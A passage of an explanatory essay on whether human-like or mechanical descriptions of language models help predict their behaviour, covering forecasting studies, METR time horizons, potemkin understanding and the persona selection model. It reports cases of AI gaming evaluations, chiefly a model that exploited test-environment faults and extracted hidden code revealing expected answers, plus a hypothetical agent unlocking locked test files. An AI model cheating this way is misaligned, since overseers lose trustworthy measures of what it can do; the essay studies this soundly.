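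For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't revise their estimate, but their revisions followed a pattern. The researchers trained BERT, a small language model, to predict which pairs would lead to a revision. Given one pair that did and one that didn't, BERT picked the right one 81% of the time, compared with 60% for a method that used only whether the first answer was correct. People also revised their estimates more often after a wrong answer than after a correct one.

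Vafa and colleagues then used BERT's output as a stand-in for people's beliefs and compared it with the real answers of eight models. They scored each belief as

y·b + α(1 − y)(1 − b),

where y is 1 if the model answered correctly and 0 if it didn't, b is the believed probability of a correct answer, and α is the cost of trusting a wrong answer relative to that of passing up a right one. They rescaled the average to lie between 0 and 1. With α = 1, which suits a user who relies on the model whenever its chances seem better than even, GPT-4 had the best score, 0.569, and the much weaker Alpaca had the worst, 0.466. With α = 99, for a user who wants to be 99% sure, the order reversed: Alpaca had 0.392 and GPT-4 had 0.379.

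Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence, but the effect is small. At α = 99, the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubted wrong answers, and they doubted GPT-4's only slightly less than Alpaca's. Some individual failures are more striking. For example, Llama-2 70B correctly tracked the players in a soccer puzzle, then failed a puzzle with nearly the same wording.

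None of this shows that people were treating the model as a person, but a smaller experiment in the same paper comes closer to showing it. Participants saw answers to high school chemistry questions and logic puzzles. They knew that some answers came from language models and some from people, but not which were which. When the answers came from a person, and participants were confident that the next one would be right, it usually was, and the more confident they were, the more often it was right. This relationship was much less clear for language models, so the same expectations predicted people's success better than models'. But the experiment covered only two kinds of question, and participants couldn't adjust for the source of an answer because they didn't know it.

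Some participants in these surveys also explained their estimates, and not all used human analogies. At least two described the model mechanically, though poorly. One supposed the model had a database of questions with known answers, and another reasoned about what people can find by searching online.

### What people find difficult

If a language model is like a person, problems that are hard for people should also be hard for the model. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) tested this expectation in *Human Learning about AI*. They took 414 multiple-choice mathematics problems from international school tests and measured each problem's difficulty by the percentage of adults who got it wrong. They then gave the problems to the August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5, which got about one in five wrong, both among problems that were easy for people and among those that were hard.

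Other participants solved ten of the problems themselves and estimated the chance that a randomly chosen person (222 participants) or ChatGPT (911 participants) had solved each one. They earned more money for more accurate estimates.

| | Forecasts about a person | Forecasts about ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Average forecast | 64% | 80% |
| Actual success rate | 67% | 82% |
| Change in forecast when difficulty rises by 10 points | −6.5 points | −3.2 points |
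| Change in actual success when the forecast rises by 10 points | +5.8 points | +0.6 points |

People were nearly right about how many problems ChatGPT would solve, but could barely predict which ones. They gave it about a 90% chance on the easiest problems and 65% on the hardest, when an accurate estimate would have been about 80% for both. Expecting ChatGPT to struggle with the problems that people find hard made their predictions worse.

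People also lost more confidence in ChatGPT when it failed an easy problem than a hard one. This makes sense when judging a person, since an adult who can't do fourth-grade arithmetic is unlikely to manage high school algebra. But ChatGPT's failures on easy problems were no more informative than its failures on hard ones.

The two researchers found similar behaviour among parents who saw mistakes by Dewey, a chatbot that answers questions about pregnancy and children. When asked which car seat to buy, such a chatbot might explain where to install one or recommend a brand of baby food. Both answers are useless, but the second is a stranger mistake for a person to make. Parents who saw the stranger kind of mistake lost more trust, and 39% of them chose to receive a link to the chatbot, compared with 49% of those who saw the more reasonable kind. Dewey uses a numerical measure of similarity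 to match each question to the closest one in a stock of prepared questions. Someone who knew this would have been less surprised by an answer about baby food and had less reason to think that the other answers were bad.

A mechanical description might not have led to better forecasts about ChatGPT. Dreyfuss and Raux compare their participants with an imagined forecaster who knows that ChatGPT does best on problems resembling its training data, and who therefore ignores how hard the problems are for humans. But a forecaster who knows this could also reason that simple arithmetic is more common on the internet than advanced algebra, and so expect ChatGPT to do worse on the harder problems, just as the participants did.

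Dreyfuss and Raux also tested Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, and the human analogy was roughly right for it. Bard's success rate fell by about 3 points for every 10 points of human difficulty, almost exactly the decline that people had expected from ChatGPT. GPT-4 solved nearly all of the problems. These results describe the chatbots of 2023, and school mathematics is now too easy to test people's expectations of a leading model. On some other kinds of work, the time a task takes a person helps predict whether a model will complete it.

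### Forecasts about choices and character

In later studies, people predicted a model's choices rather than its abilities. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2025), people made a series of economic decisions, such as how much risk to take and how much to share with others. They then predicted what GPT-4o would choose on behalf of a human user, and earned a bonus if they came close. For every decision, the average prediction was much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose.

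People also expected GPT-4o to choose as they themselves had. He and colleagues describe the two tendencies with a formula:

forecast = ρ·a + (1 − ρ)·m + r·(g − m).

Here a is the forecaster's own choice, m is the average human choice and g is the model's choice. A perfect forecaster has ρ = 0 and r = 1, so the forecast equals g. If people invest $50 of $100 on average and the model invests $80, a forecaster with ρ = 0.5 and r = 0.25 who would invest $70 herself predicts $35 + $25 + $7.50 = $67.50. Her forecast is too low, but it would be even lower if she were more cautious with her own money. Everyone was predicting the same choice by the same model, so any differences that came from their own preferences were errors.

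People who had used AI more did not forecast any better. Participants projected their own preferences onto other people about as much as onto GPT-4o, yet they predicted other people's choices considerably more accurately, so the human analogy again worked better for humans than for the model. Still, for someone who knows nothing about how GPT-4o invests, what people do is not an absurd first guess about a program that is choosing for a person, and the study does not identify a better one.

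Human terms did better in *Neural Transparency* (2025), in which 80 people wrote instructions for a chatbot and predicted how strongly it would show traits such as empathy and sycophancy. The researchers compared these predictions with measurements of activity inside the model that they associated with each trait. Predictions and measurements were positively correlated for all fifteen traits they could analyse, so people's ordinary understanding of character gave them some idea of which instructions would strengthen a trait. But people expected more of the desirable traits, and less sycophancy, than the researchers measured. The chatbot's conversations might not match these internal measurements exactly.

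Models may also be getting easier to describe in agent-like terms. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) reports that a single "belief", inferred statistically from a model's choices, predicted its actions in unfamiliar settings. The predictions were more accurate for more capable models, but no person made them. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and nobody appears to have repeated the surveys by Vafa and colleagues or Dreyfuss and Raux with the strongest models of 2026.

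### Changing only the words

People in all of these studies brought their own ideas about AI. To measure the effect of the vocabulary, researchers have to vary it. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) varied it in a study of 815 American adults between January and May 2026.

They chose three published articles about language models and three about recommendation systems, the software that suggests films or products. They shortened each set to seven or eight pages and edited it into two versions that gave the same facts, one with anthropomorphic language and one without. In the anthropomorphic version, nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", which became "the mechanisms behind them" in the other. Similarly, recommendation systems were either "smart engines" that make predictions or algorithms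 that companies use to make predictions.

Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading. The questions covered who is to blame when AI causes harm, whether humans could lose control of it, whether it will replace doctors and teachers, whether safety testing works, and whether AI is good for society. Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors to compare how much each group's answers changed. A Bayes factor is how many times more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under another.

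The wording made little or no difference. With both technologies combined, the results on twelve of the thirteen measures supported the hypothesis of no effect, and the other was inconclusive. For language models alone, there was weak evidence of an effect on one measure, whether AI will match human teachers within 10 to 20 years, which is not surprising with thirteen measures. Participants also wrote a short description of a conversation with a chatbot before and after reading, and those who read the anthropomorphic text about language models didn't use more human terms than those who read the other version. Hou and colleagues point out that an earlier experiment by Inie, Bender and two others also found no effect on trust, although Bender and Inie are leading critics of this vocabulary.

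A fifth group read articles about catastrophic dangers from AI. Their opinion of AI's effect on society became much more negative (Bayes factor of about 147,000 in favour of a change), so reading a few articles in a single session can change people's minds. Their confidence in safety testing also fell, but the survey asked different questions about testing before and after, and the analysis had no comparison group, so some of the fall may be due to the change in questions.

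These results all concern attitudes, and no participant predicted what a model would do. The study did include a reading test, but only to exclude people who scored below 7 out of 9. Among those who read about language models, 25 of 200 failed with the anthropomorphic version and 38 of 200 with the other. This is weak evidence that human terms are easier to follow, because the gap could be due to chance and there was no such gap for recommendation systems. The test also measured only whether people understood an article, and someone can do that perfectly and still be unable to predict what a chatbot will do next.

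The experiment therefore weakens the claim that a few human terms in a news article quickly distort public opinion. It leaves open whether such terms distort opinion over years, as Hou and colleagues acknowledge, and whether they make people better or worse at predicting what language models do.

### Morgan and the black box

A second experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux comes closest to answering the question about prediction. Participants chose whether to give each of 60 mathematics problems to a random person or to an AI, and after each choice they saw whether the problem had been solved. People solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of each, so the best policy was to give the easy problems to people and the hard ones to the AI.

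*Dynamic AI Adoption under Anthropomorphic Beliefs* (Raux, 2024) reports an experiment in which half of the participants met the AI as "Morgan", with a human-like logo, answers that appeared as if typed, and instructions in the active voice. The others read about a "black box". At the end, everyone chose who should solve a final set of problems. In the Morgan group, 34% gave the AI both kinds of problem, compared with 15% in the black-box group. The experiment was registered beforehand, and Dreyfuss and Raux had predicted this difference. The black-box group also chose the best policy more often, 73% compared with 55%. That second result is less secure, because it comes from only 117 people. In an earlier, larger sample, the black-box group was again less likely to give the AI both kinds of problem, but no more likely to choose the best policy. Dreyfuss and Raux think many people in the earlier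 sample had misjudged which problems were hard, so they labelled the problems more clearly the second time.

Participants also estimated the AI's success rate, which makes it possible to score them:

| | Easy problems, at the start | Hard problems, at the start | Easy problems, at the end | Hard problems, at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morgan | 89% | 79% | 71% | 70% |
| Black box | 75% | 63% | 61% | 65% |
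| Actual success rate | 66% | 66% | 66% | 66% |

At the start, the black-box group's estimates were much closer to the AI's true success rate, but experience had removed most of the difference by the end. The early advantage may have been luck. Calling something a black box makes people less sure of it and moves their estimates towards 50%, which helps if the true figure is 66%. If the AI had solved 90% of the problems, the Morgan group would have started out closer.

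The groups also differed in several ways at once, so nobody can tell whether the name, the logo, the typing or the grammar mattered. The term "black box" doesn't describe the training data or how the system produces an answer, so the experiment compares a human-like presentation with almost no description rather than with a mechanical one.

### A fairer test

No published study seems to have randomly assigned people to read an anthropomorphic, agent-like or mechanical description of the same model and then scored how well they predicted its behavior, though such a study would not be difficult to run.

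Suppose the model is a coding agent. Every participant would read that developers trained it to predict text, then rewarded it when its programs passed tests, and that it can run commands on a computer. One group would read nothing else. A second would also read that the agent is eager to please and gets frustrated when it fails. A third would also read that it has the goal of passing tests and looks for the shortest way to do so. A fourth would also read that training has made certain outputs more probable in situations similar to those where they earned rewards. Supporters of each description should write it before anyone chooses the situations to forecast. The name, layout and length should be the same for all groups.

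Participants would then forecast what the agent does in perhaps thirty situations. For example, if an engineer locks the test files, participants would estimate how often in 100 runs the agent tries to unlock them. Some situations should be ones where the people who wrote the descriptions expect different results. Others should be chosen at random from ordinary work, because a description that helps only in specially chosen cases is of little use to engineers. Both kinds should include questions about what the agent can do and how it behaves, since a human analogy could help predict one but not the other.

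The researchers could use the Brier score, which is the average over all runs of

(p − y)²,

where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the agent does the thing and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. If the agent tries to unlock the files in 30 of 100 runs, someone who forecast 80% scores 0.3 × 0.04 + 0.7 × 0.64 = 0.46. Someone who forecast 40% scores 0.22. Always answering 50% gives 0.25, so the first person would have done better to admit that she had no idea. A description helps if the people who read it score better than those who read only the facts.

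If the groups score the same, the descriptions may be equally good, or participants may have ignored them. Macrine (2026) predicts that people will react to a fluent system as they would to a person, whatever they believe about it. The researchers should therefore test whether participants understood the descriptions and ask them to explain some of their forecasts.

In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (2026), participants tried to predict the output of algorithms that ranked items by a hidden rule. Those who worked out the exact rule were right 97.5% of the time, so a correct mechanical account was easy to apply. But almost nobody worked out the rule when it was not simple or did not readily come to mind. The proposed experiment would give people a mechanical account of a language model. The model's full workings would not fit on one page, so the experiment would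 test whether a summary short enough to read is still accurate enough to help people predict what the model does.

The experiment should also include people who build or study language models, randomly assigned in the same way. Nearly all the evidence so far comes from the public, and specialists have seen far more of what models do. They may still make the same mistakes. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) warns that when a model's answers resemble people's, researchers can wrongly expect the resemblance to extend to related tasks. Experience with AI didn't improve forecasts in the study by He and colleagues, but their participants had mostly gained that experience as ordinary users, who rarely have to write down what a chatbot will do and then check.

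## Human tests and human difficulty as guides to benchmark results

Developers announce a new language model with its scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a marking scheme. Many benchmarks consist of exams written for people, such as school tests, mathematics competitions and medical licensing papers. Someone who reads that a model passed a medical exam may expect it to be useful on a hospital ward, because that is what the result would mean for a junior doctor. That expectation could be wrong, because nobody has yet tried the model on that work.

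### The premise behind human exams

A game theory exam might have ten questions, yet the lecturer trusts a student who passes it to solve thousands of other problems. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) explain why this usually works in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*. People could in principle misunderstand a concept in countless ways, but in practice they do so in a few regular ways. Someone who believes that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one or two questions are enough to reveal the misunderstanding.

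Stated formally, an interpretation f of a concept gives each relevant piece of text the value 1 if it is a valid use of the concept and 0 if it isn't. The correct interpretation is f*, and F_h is the set of interpretations that people might hold. A small set of questions S is a "keystone" if, for every f in F_h,

f(x) = f*(x) for all x in S implies f = f*.

In other words, nobody who misunderstands the concept in a human way can answer all the questions in S correctly. A language model might misunderstand it in some other way, answer them all correctly and still get other questions about the concept wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues call this "potemkin understanding", after the sham villages that Grigory Potemkin is said to have built to impress Catherine the Great.

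Exam results support some predictions without this premise. A model that correctly answers 95% of a random sample of exam questions should get about 95% on another random sample from the same pool, and this statistical reasoning applies to any system. The premise is needed only to predict performance on a different kind of task.

### Defining a concept and using it

Mancoridis and colleagues tested the premise with 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, such as slant rhyme, strict dominance and the sunk cost fallacy. They asked seven models to define each concept, and the researchers marked the definitions. For the same concepts, the models then had to judge whether something was an example, produce an example that met certain constraints, and edit a text so that it became an example or stopped being one. Economics PhD students wrote the game theory examples.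 For the biases, behavioural scientists labelled posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting.

The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time, but after a correct definition they still got 40% of the production tasks, 40% of the editing tasks and about 27% of the judging tasks wrong. If the exam premise held for these models, they would rarely have failed after defining a concept correctly. The paper reports the judging failure rate as 0.55, on a scale where 1 means random guessing between yes and no. In one case, GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, then filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked whether the word rhymed, it correctly answered that it didn't.

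This is good evidence that a model's definitions are a poor guide to how it will use a concept. It is weaker evidence against human comparisons in general, because Mancoridis and colleagues treat it as true by definition that a person who passes a keystone can use the concept, and they count a correct definition as a keystone. Many teachers have met students who can recite the definition of a Pareto optimum but can't recognise one, which is why good exams ask for more than definitions. Someone who pictured the model as a student who crammed from the textbook would have expected many of these failures, though probably not the one with the rhyme. All seven models date from 2024 or early 2025. DeepSeek-R1, which its developers trained to reason at length before answering, had the lowest failure rate at judging examples but tied for the highest at editing them.

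Much stronger models still do worse at work than their test scores would suggest in a person. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the group's standard for an employee, including the two that lead its index of AI capabilities. A person who outscored every other applicant on such a wide range of tests would be an obvious hire.

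### Human time as a measure of difficulty

The research organisation METR measures how long a task takes a skilled person and uses that time to predict whether a model will complete it. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks, most of them in software, that took people from about a second to 30 hours. One of the easiest was to pick out the shell script from four file names, and one eight-hour task was to make a program for testing trading strategies run thirty times faster. Professionals with an average of about five years' experience made over 800 timed attempts, totalling 2,529 hours.

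The researchers then ran each model on the tasks, about eight times per task, and fitted a curve to its successes and failures:

p = σ(β(log h − log t)).

Here p is the probability that the model completes the task, t is the time the task takes a person, and h is the model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and the function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns any number into a probability. If β is 1 and the logarithms are natural, the formula simplifies to h/(h + t). OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes, so with that β it should complete 80% of the tasks that take a person 27 minutes and 20% of those that take a little over seven hours. The real curves were slightly flatter, with models' 80% horizons four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

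The logarithm of human time predicted the models' average success rate well, accounting for about four-fifths of the variation (an R² of 0.80 to 0.83). Individual models' results are less regular than this average, however. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, whose horizon was then 2 hours and 17 minutes, always completed about a third of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who knew only the human time would have given GPT-5 roughly even odds on each of these tasks.

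In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) tested the method on tasks they had not used to fit the curves. They divided METR's later suite of 228 tasks into related families, fitted their formulas to four-fifths of the families and predicted the results on the rest, repeating this until they had predicted every task. They conclude that the time a task takes humans is strongly predictive across the whole suite but has very little predictive value between 2 and 30 minutes. Tasks in that range are about equally hard for AI systems, so a model's horizon can rise from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours. When they replaced METR's straight line with a flexible curve, their predictions improved on every measure they tried.

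None of this requires a model to get bored, tired or confused as a person might. METR's own explanation, in METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), is that agents have more trouble stringing many actions together than with the single steps. A task that takes a person longer usually has more steps, and each is another chance to go wrong. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord suggests that an agent may have a roughly constant chance of failing for each minute of human work that a task contains. Its success rate would then halve with every further stretch of h minutes:

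p = 2^(−t/h).

Ord's formula implies that the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues measured between a quarter and a sixth, so the formula is at best an approximation. But it shows that human time could predict a model's success merely because longer tasks contain more opportunities for error.

The human measurement is not always necessary. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each AI's general ability from how many tasks it solved and how hard those tasks were for AI systems. After rescaling, these abilities matched METR's horizons almost exactly (R² = 0.996). METR's chart of rapid progress would therefore look much the same if it plotted these abilities instead of human time. Human time adds a unit that readers understand and, more usefully, a way to estimate how hard a new task will be before any model has tried it.

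### Where human time is a poor guide

The time a task takes depends on who does it. Kwa and colleagues tested this with problems in METR's own software. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix them as the code's maintainers, and the AI agents' success fitted the contractors' times much better than the maintainers'. METR therefore advises people to think of a two-hour task as one that would take a new employee or a freelancer two hours. This comparison improves predictions because newcomers and AI agents both lack the background knowledge that maintainers have built up.

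Models also did worse than would be expected from human completion times on "messier" tasks, such as those where the agent gets little feedback or has to find information it wasn't given. Outside software, the relationship can be weak. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR found little connection between human time and success in understanding videos. They also report that Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, found human time a poor predictor across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. Ord mentions simple spatial puzzles that people solve quickly but AI agents often failed, and jobs that would take people an extremely long time but an AI very little.

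Much of METR's original material is now too easy for current models. METR (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks in January and found that horizons had doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, on 20 November. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is now about 3.6 months.

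| Model | Year | Time horizon at 50% success | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds | Kwa and colleagues |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | about 4 minutes | Nguyen and Fithian |
| o3 | 2025 | about 2 hours | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | about 5 hours | METR |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 2026 | at least 16 hours | The Decoder |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | about a working week | Faisal |

The longer horizons are much less certain than the shorter ones. In the January suite, METR timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the others. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the results with the uncertainty in the human times included. The doubling time barely changed, but a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between two people would make every horizon 2.3 times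 longer or shorter.

Cheating causes a different kind of uncertainty. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited faults in the test environment more often than any public model that METR had run on its standard set-up. In one task it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. The model's time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted attempts that involved cheating as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them, and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these figures a robust measurement. The time people take on a task is a sensible measure of difficulty only if the model does the same task, and a model that extracts the answer has done a different and possibly much shorter one.

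The November update also included work that a computer can't easily mark. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In coding and mathematics, developers can reward correct results directly, which is much harder where success is ill-defined or slow to appear. That is a reason to expect weaker results on judgement than on code, and the length of the tasks in human hours would not have revealed it.

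In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that the same problem affects real work at AI companies. He compared horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use models. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's own figure and 41 times longer than Google's. Part of the gap may come from the extrapolation, since METR had not measured those horizons directly. But a gap that large is hard to attribute to extrapolation alone, and METR's findings about messy tasks give reason to expect a gap in this direction.

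### Rating what a question demands

Two tasks that each take an hour can make very different demands, and Lexin Zhou and colleagues have spent several years looking for a better description of difficulty than time. In their 2024 *Nature* paper, *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, they compared successive models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on tasks such as addition, anagrams and science questions. Questions that people expected to be hard were generally harder for the models too. But even the largest models still made mistakes on some easy questions, so there was no level of difficulty at which users could safely stop checking answers. Most of the improvement came on hard questions. Newer models also declined fewer questions and gave more wrong answers instead.

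Those results are for models that are now old, but they explain the design of the group's next project, *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025). The researchers wrote 18 rubrics for what a question demands of whoever answers it. GPT-4o rates each question from 0 to 5 on scales such as logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science, spatial reasoning, and modelling other minds, according to *Scales++* (2025), a later study that uses the method. A physics problem might get 4 for quantitative reasoning and 0 for modelling other minds, while a question about why a guest left a party early might get the reverse.

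A model's results on many rated questions give it an ability level on each scale, roughly the demand at which it succeeds half the time. If it usually succeeds at level 3 in quantitative reasoning but not at level 4, it will probably fail the physics problem. Zhou and colleagues trained a second program, an "assessor", to make such predictions from all the ratings at once. They tested it on questions from tasks and whole benchmarks it had not seen. The assessor predicted success better than programs that relied on the wording of the question, and its advantage was greatest on unfamiliar benchmarks.

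Microsoft Research, which took part in the work, reported about 88% accuracy in predicting whether GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B would answer correctly. This is less impressive than it sounds, because always predicting success would be right 80% of the time for a model that gets 80% of its answers right. The comparison with the other programs is more informative. They had access to the same questions, so the ratings must have captured something about difficulty that applies to new material and is not easy to infer from the wording alone.

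METR's method uses the time people take on tasks, but it doesn't rely on human psychology. Its formula would work the same way with times from another species if they predicted success equally well. The general scales borrow more, since psychologists developed categories such as attention, reasoning and "mind modelling" to describe people and animals. However, Zhou and colleagues apply these categories to the questions. A question rated 4 for modelling other minds requires working out what several people believe, but the rating doesn't specify how a model does so. The method also measures each ability separately instead of assuming that a model strong in one will be strong in those that go with it in people.

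Human terms had limited success here. Describing models in terms of human abilities helped researchers predict which questions a model would get right, once they stopped assuming that its abilities would combine as a person's do. The lay forecasters who expected ChatGPT to struggle with whatever people find hard were still making that assumption.

### A prediction from the training objective

Researchers can also forecast test results from a mechanical description of a model. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), R. Thomas McCoy and colleagues reasoned from the pre-training objective that a model should be more accurate when the correct answer is a likely piece of text, even in tasks where likelihood ought to make no difference.

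One of their tasks was to decode a message in which every letter had moved a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "Stay here" becomes "Fgnl urer". The rule is completely mechanical, and a person with a pencil could decode nonsense as reliably as sense. For a language model, though, the answer depends both on the code and on what usually appears in text. By Bayes' rule,

P(answer | code) ∝ P(code | answer) × P(answer).

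Suppose the model processes the code imperfectly, so that the code favours the right word by only 3 to 1 over a similar one. If the wrong word is ten times as common in that position, the model will favour it by 10 to 3, giving the right word a probability of 3/13, or 23%. If the right word is instead ten times as common, its probability is 30/31, or 97%.

The results matched McCoy and colleagues' prediction. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sequence of words and 13% when it was an unlikely one. This doesn't fully distinguish their account from a comparison with people, because a hurried person would also guess at familiar phrases. A second prediction, also confirmed, distinguishes them better. GPT-4 was much better at decoding a shift of 13 letters than a shift of two, although people find it easier to count two letters along the alphabet than thirteen.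 Internet forums have long used a shift of 13 to hide jokes and plot spoilers, while hardly anyone uses a shift of two.

This evidence does well on the four questions from the discussion of fair tests. The researchers derived the claim from the training objective, a human comparison led to a different expectation, GPT-4's results could have contradicted the claim, and marking a decoded message requires little interpretation. The researchers also specified which answers were likely and measured the difference, which avoided the vague mechanical explanation that the model produces whatever is likely.

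In 2024 McCoy and colleagues repeated the tests with OpenAI's o1, which writes a long chain of thought before it answers. It was far more accurate than the earlier models, and much of their weakness on rare versions of common tasks, such as forming an acronym from the second letter of each word, had disappeared. But its accuracy at decoding still ranged from 47% for the least likely messages to 92% for the most likely, and it wrote longer chains of thought for the unlikely ones. OpenAI had trained o1 to reach correct answers as well as to predict text, so a complete mechanical account needed to include both kinds of training. The original prediction still identified the harder cases, but it couldn't be used to estimate how well a later model would do on them.

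### What sceptics said models could not do

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy and colleagues predicted where models would be weaker but did not declare any task impossible. They even called it remarkable that a system trained to predict words can decode encoded messages at all. Others who reasoned from the same mechanism went further and named things a text predictor would never do.

In January 2022 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said on Lex Fridman's podcast that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. He thought that no text explains this because it is too obvious to write down. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, pointed out in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that GPT-4 handled such questions easily about a year later, and they are trivial for the leading models of late 2026. LeCun's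 forecast was wrong, and GPT-4's success is also evidence against his explanation that text lacks this information, although it is an imperfect test because OpenAI had built the model to process images as well. His broader suspicion about physical common sense had more support, since Ord still listed intuitive physics among the weaknesses of AI agents in 2025.

LeCun made a more mathematical argument in a talk in March 2023. If a model has a probability e of making a fatal error with each token, and the errors are independent, the probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is

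(1 − e)^n.

If a model makes one error per thousand tokens on average, a 1,000-token answer has a 37% chance of being right, and a 10,000-token answer has a chance of about 1 in 22,000. LeCun concluded that models that generate text token by token were doomed on long answers and that nobody could fix this without replacing the design. By late 2026, models that still worked this way were completing software projects that take a person a week.

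His formula correctly predicted that models fail more often on longer tasks, and Ord's half-life is nearly the same equation. His mistake was to treat errors as fatal and e as fixed. An agent that runs its program and reads the error message can recover. Kwa and colleagues examined failed attempts by GPT-4 and found that 12 of 31 failed because the model kept repeating an action that hadn't worked. For o1, the count was 2 of 32. A forecaster can understand why models fail and still be badly wrong about their capability if he treats something engineers can improve as constant.

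The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues argued in February 2024 that language models which generate text one token at a time cannot plan by themselves. Their paper, whose title begins *LLMs Can't Plan*, attributed this to the models retrieving something close to plans they have seen instead of working out what follows from each action. Their standard test was Blocksworld, in which the solver rearranges stacks of blocks one block at a time. GPT-4 solved about a third of the problems. That September, the group tested an early version of o1, which solved 97.8%.

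The group described o1 as a "large reasoning model", a different kind of system from the ones they had written about. Lakatos allowed this sort of adjustment if it led to new predictions, and there was some basis for it, since OpenAI had trained o1 with reinforcement learning on its chains of thought. The group also ran a further test, in which they disguised the problems by replacing words such as "stack" with unrelated ones while leaving the logic the same. This should hurt a solver that depends on familiar text but not one that works only from the rules. The early o1's score fell to 52.8% on the disguised problems.

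The claim held for seven months as a forecast of what products based on language models would be able to do. More recent results weaken the idea that planning comes only from the written working. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* describes tests in which GPT-6 Astra had to answer without a chain of thought. It did much better on puzzles that require several steps of reasoning in sequence, and its time horizon was probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The claim about retrieval may still have been largely correct for GPT-4, however. A later model's success can't show how an earlier one worked, especially if developers have changed the training in between.

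People who extrapolated from how long tasks take humans, without any theory of how models work, also guessed too low, though by less. The team that tested models without a chain of thought had earlier predicted that horizons measured this way could pass 7 minutes by 2028. In January 2026 the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, gave a median of 24 hours for the longest ordinary horizon at the end of the year, with an 80th percentile of about 40 hours. By March, after METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, she already considered this forecast much too conservative (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). The horizon reported in November, a working week, is close to her 80th percentile. Because she had published a range with probabilities, she could tell within two months that she was probably wrong, and roughly by how much.

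## Training experiments and the idea that a model plays a character

Developers need to forecast how a model's behaviour will change when they train it on something new, and some do this openly in human terms. The most developed account of this kind is the persona selection model, which Marks, Lindsey and Olah set out in *The Persona Selection Model* (23 February 2026). All three work at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude.

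### How the account works

The idea that a model plays a character starts from pre-training. Suppose a model has to continue a story about Linda, who asks her former colleague David for a reference when he secretly wants the same job. The model will predict the next words better if it keeps track of what each of them wants. By predicting enough such text, a model learns to simulate many characters, or personas, including real people, fictional villains and robots from films.

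A conversation with a chatbot is then one more document, in which a character called the Assistant answers a user. Pre-training leaves open what the Assistant is like, and Marks and colleagues treat each example in post-training as evidence about it. Characters who would probably give the answer in the example become more probable, and characters who wouldn't give it become less so:

P(c | x, y) ∝ P(y | x, c) × P(c),

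where c is a character, x is the user's message and y is the Assistant's answer. The finished chatbot behaves largely as the most probable characters would. Each conversation supplies further evidence and can shift the balance again, which may matter for the spread of cheating between agents.

Before training a model to give a certain answer, a developer should therefore ask what sort of character would give it, and expect the Assistant to become more like that character in other situations too.

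Suppose a model starts out with a 95% probability that the Assistant is helpful and competent, 4% that it is careless and 1% that it is malicious. A training example then shows the Assistant slipping a security hole into someone's program. If the helpful character would do this 1% of the time, the careless one 30% and the malicious one 60%, the formula raises the probability of carelessness to 44% and of malice to 22%. If the user had asked for insecure code, all three characters would probably have written it, and the probabilities would hardly change. (These numbers are invented.)

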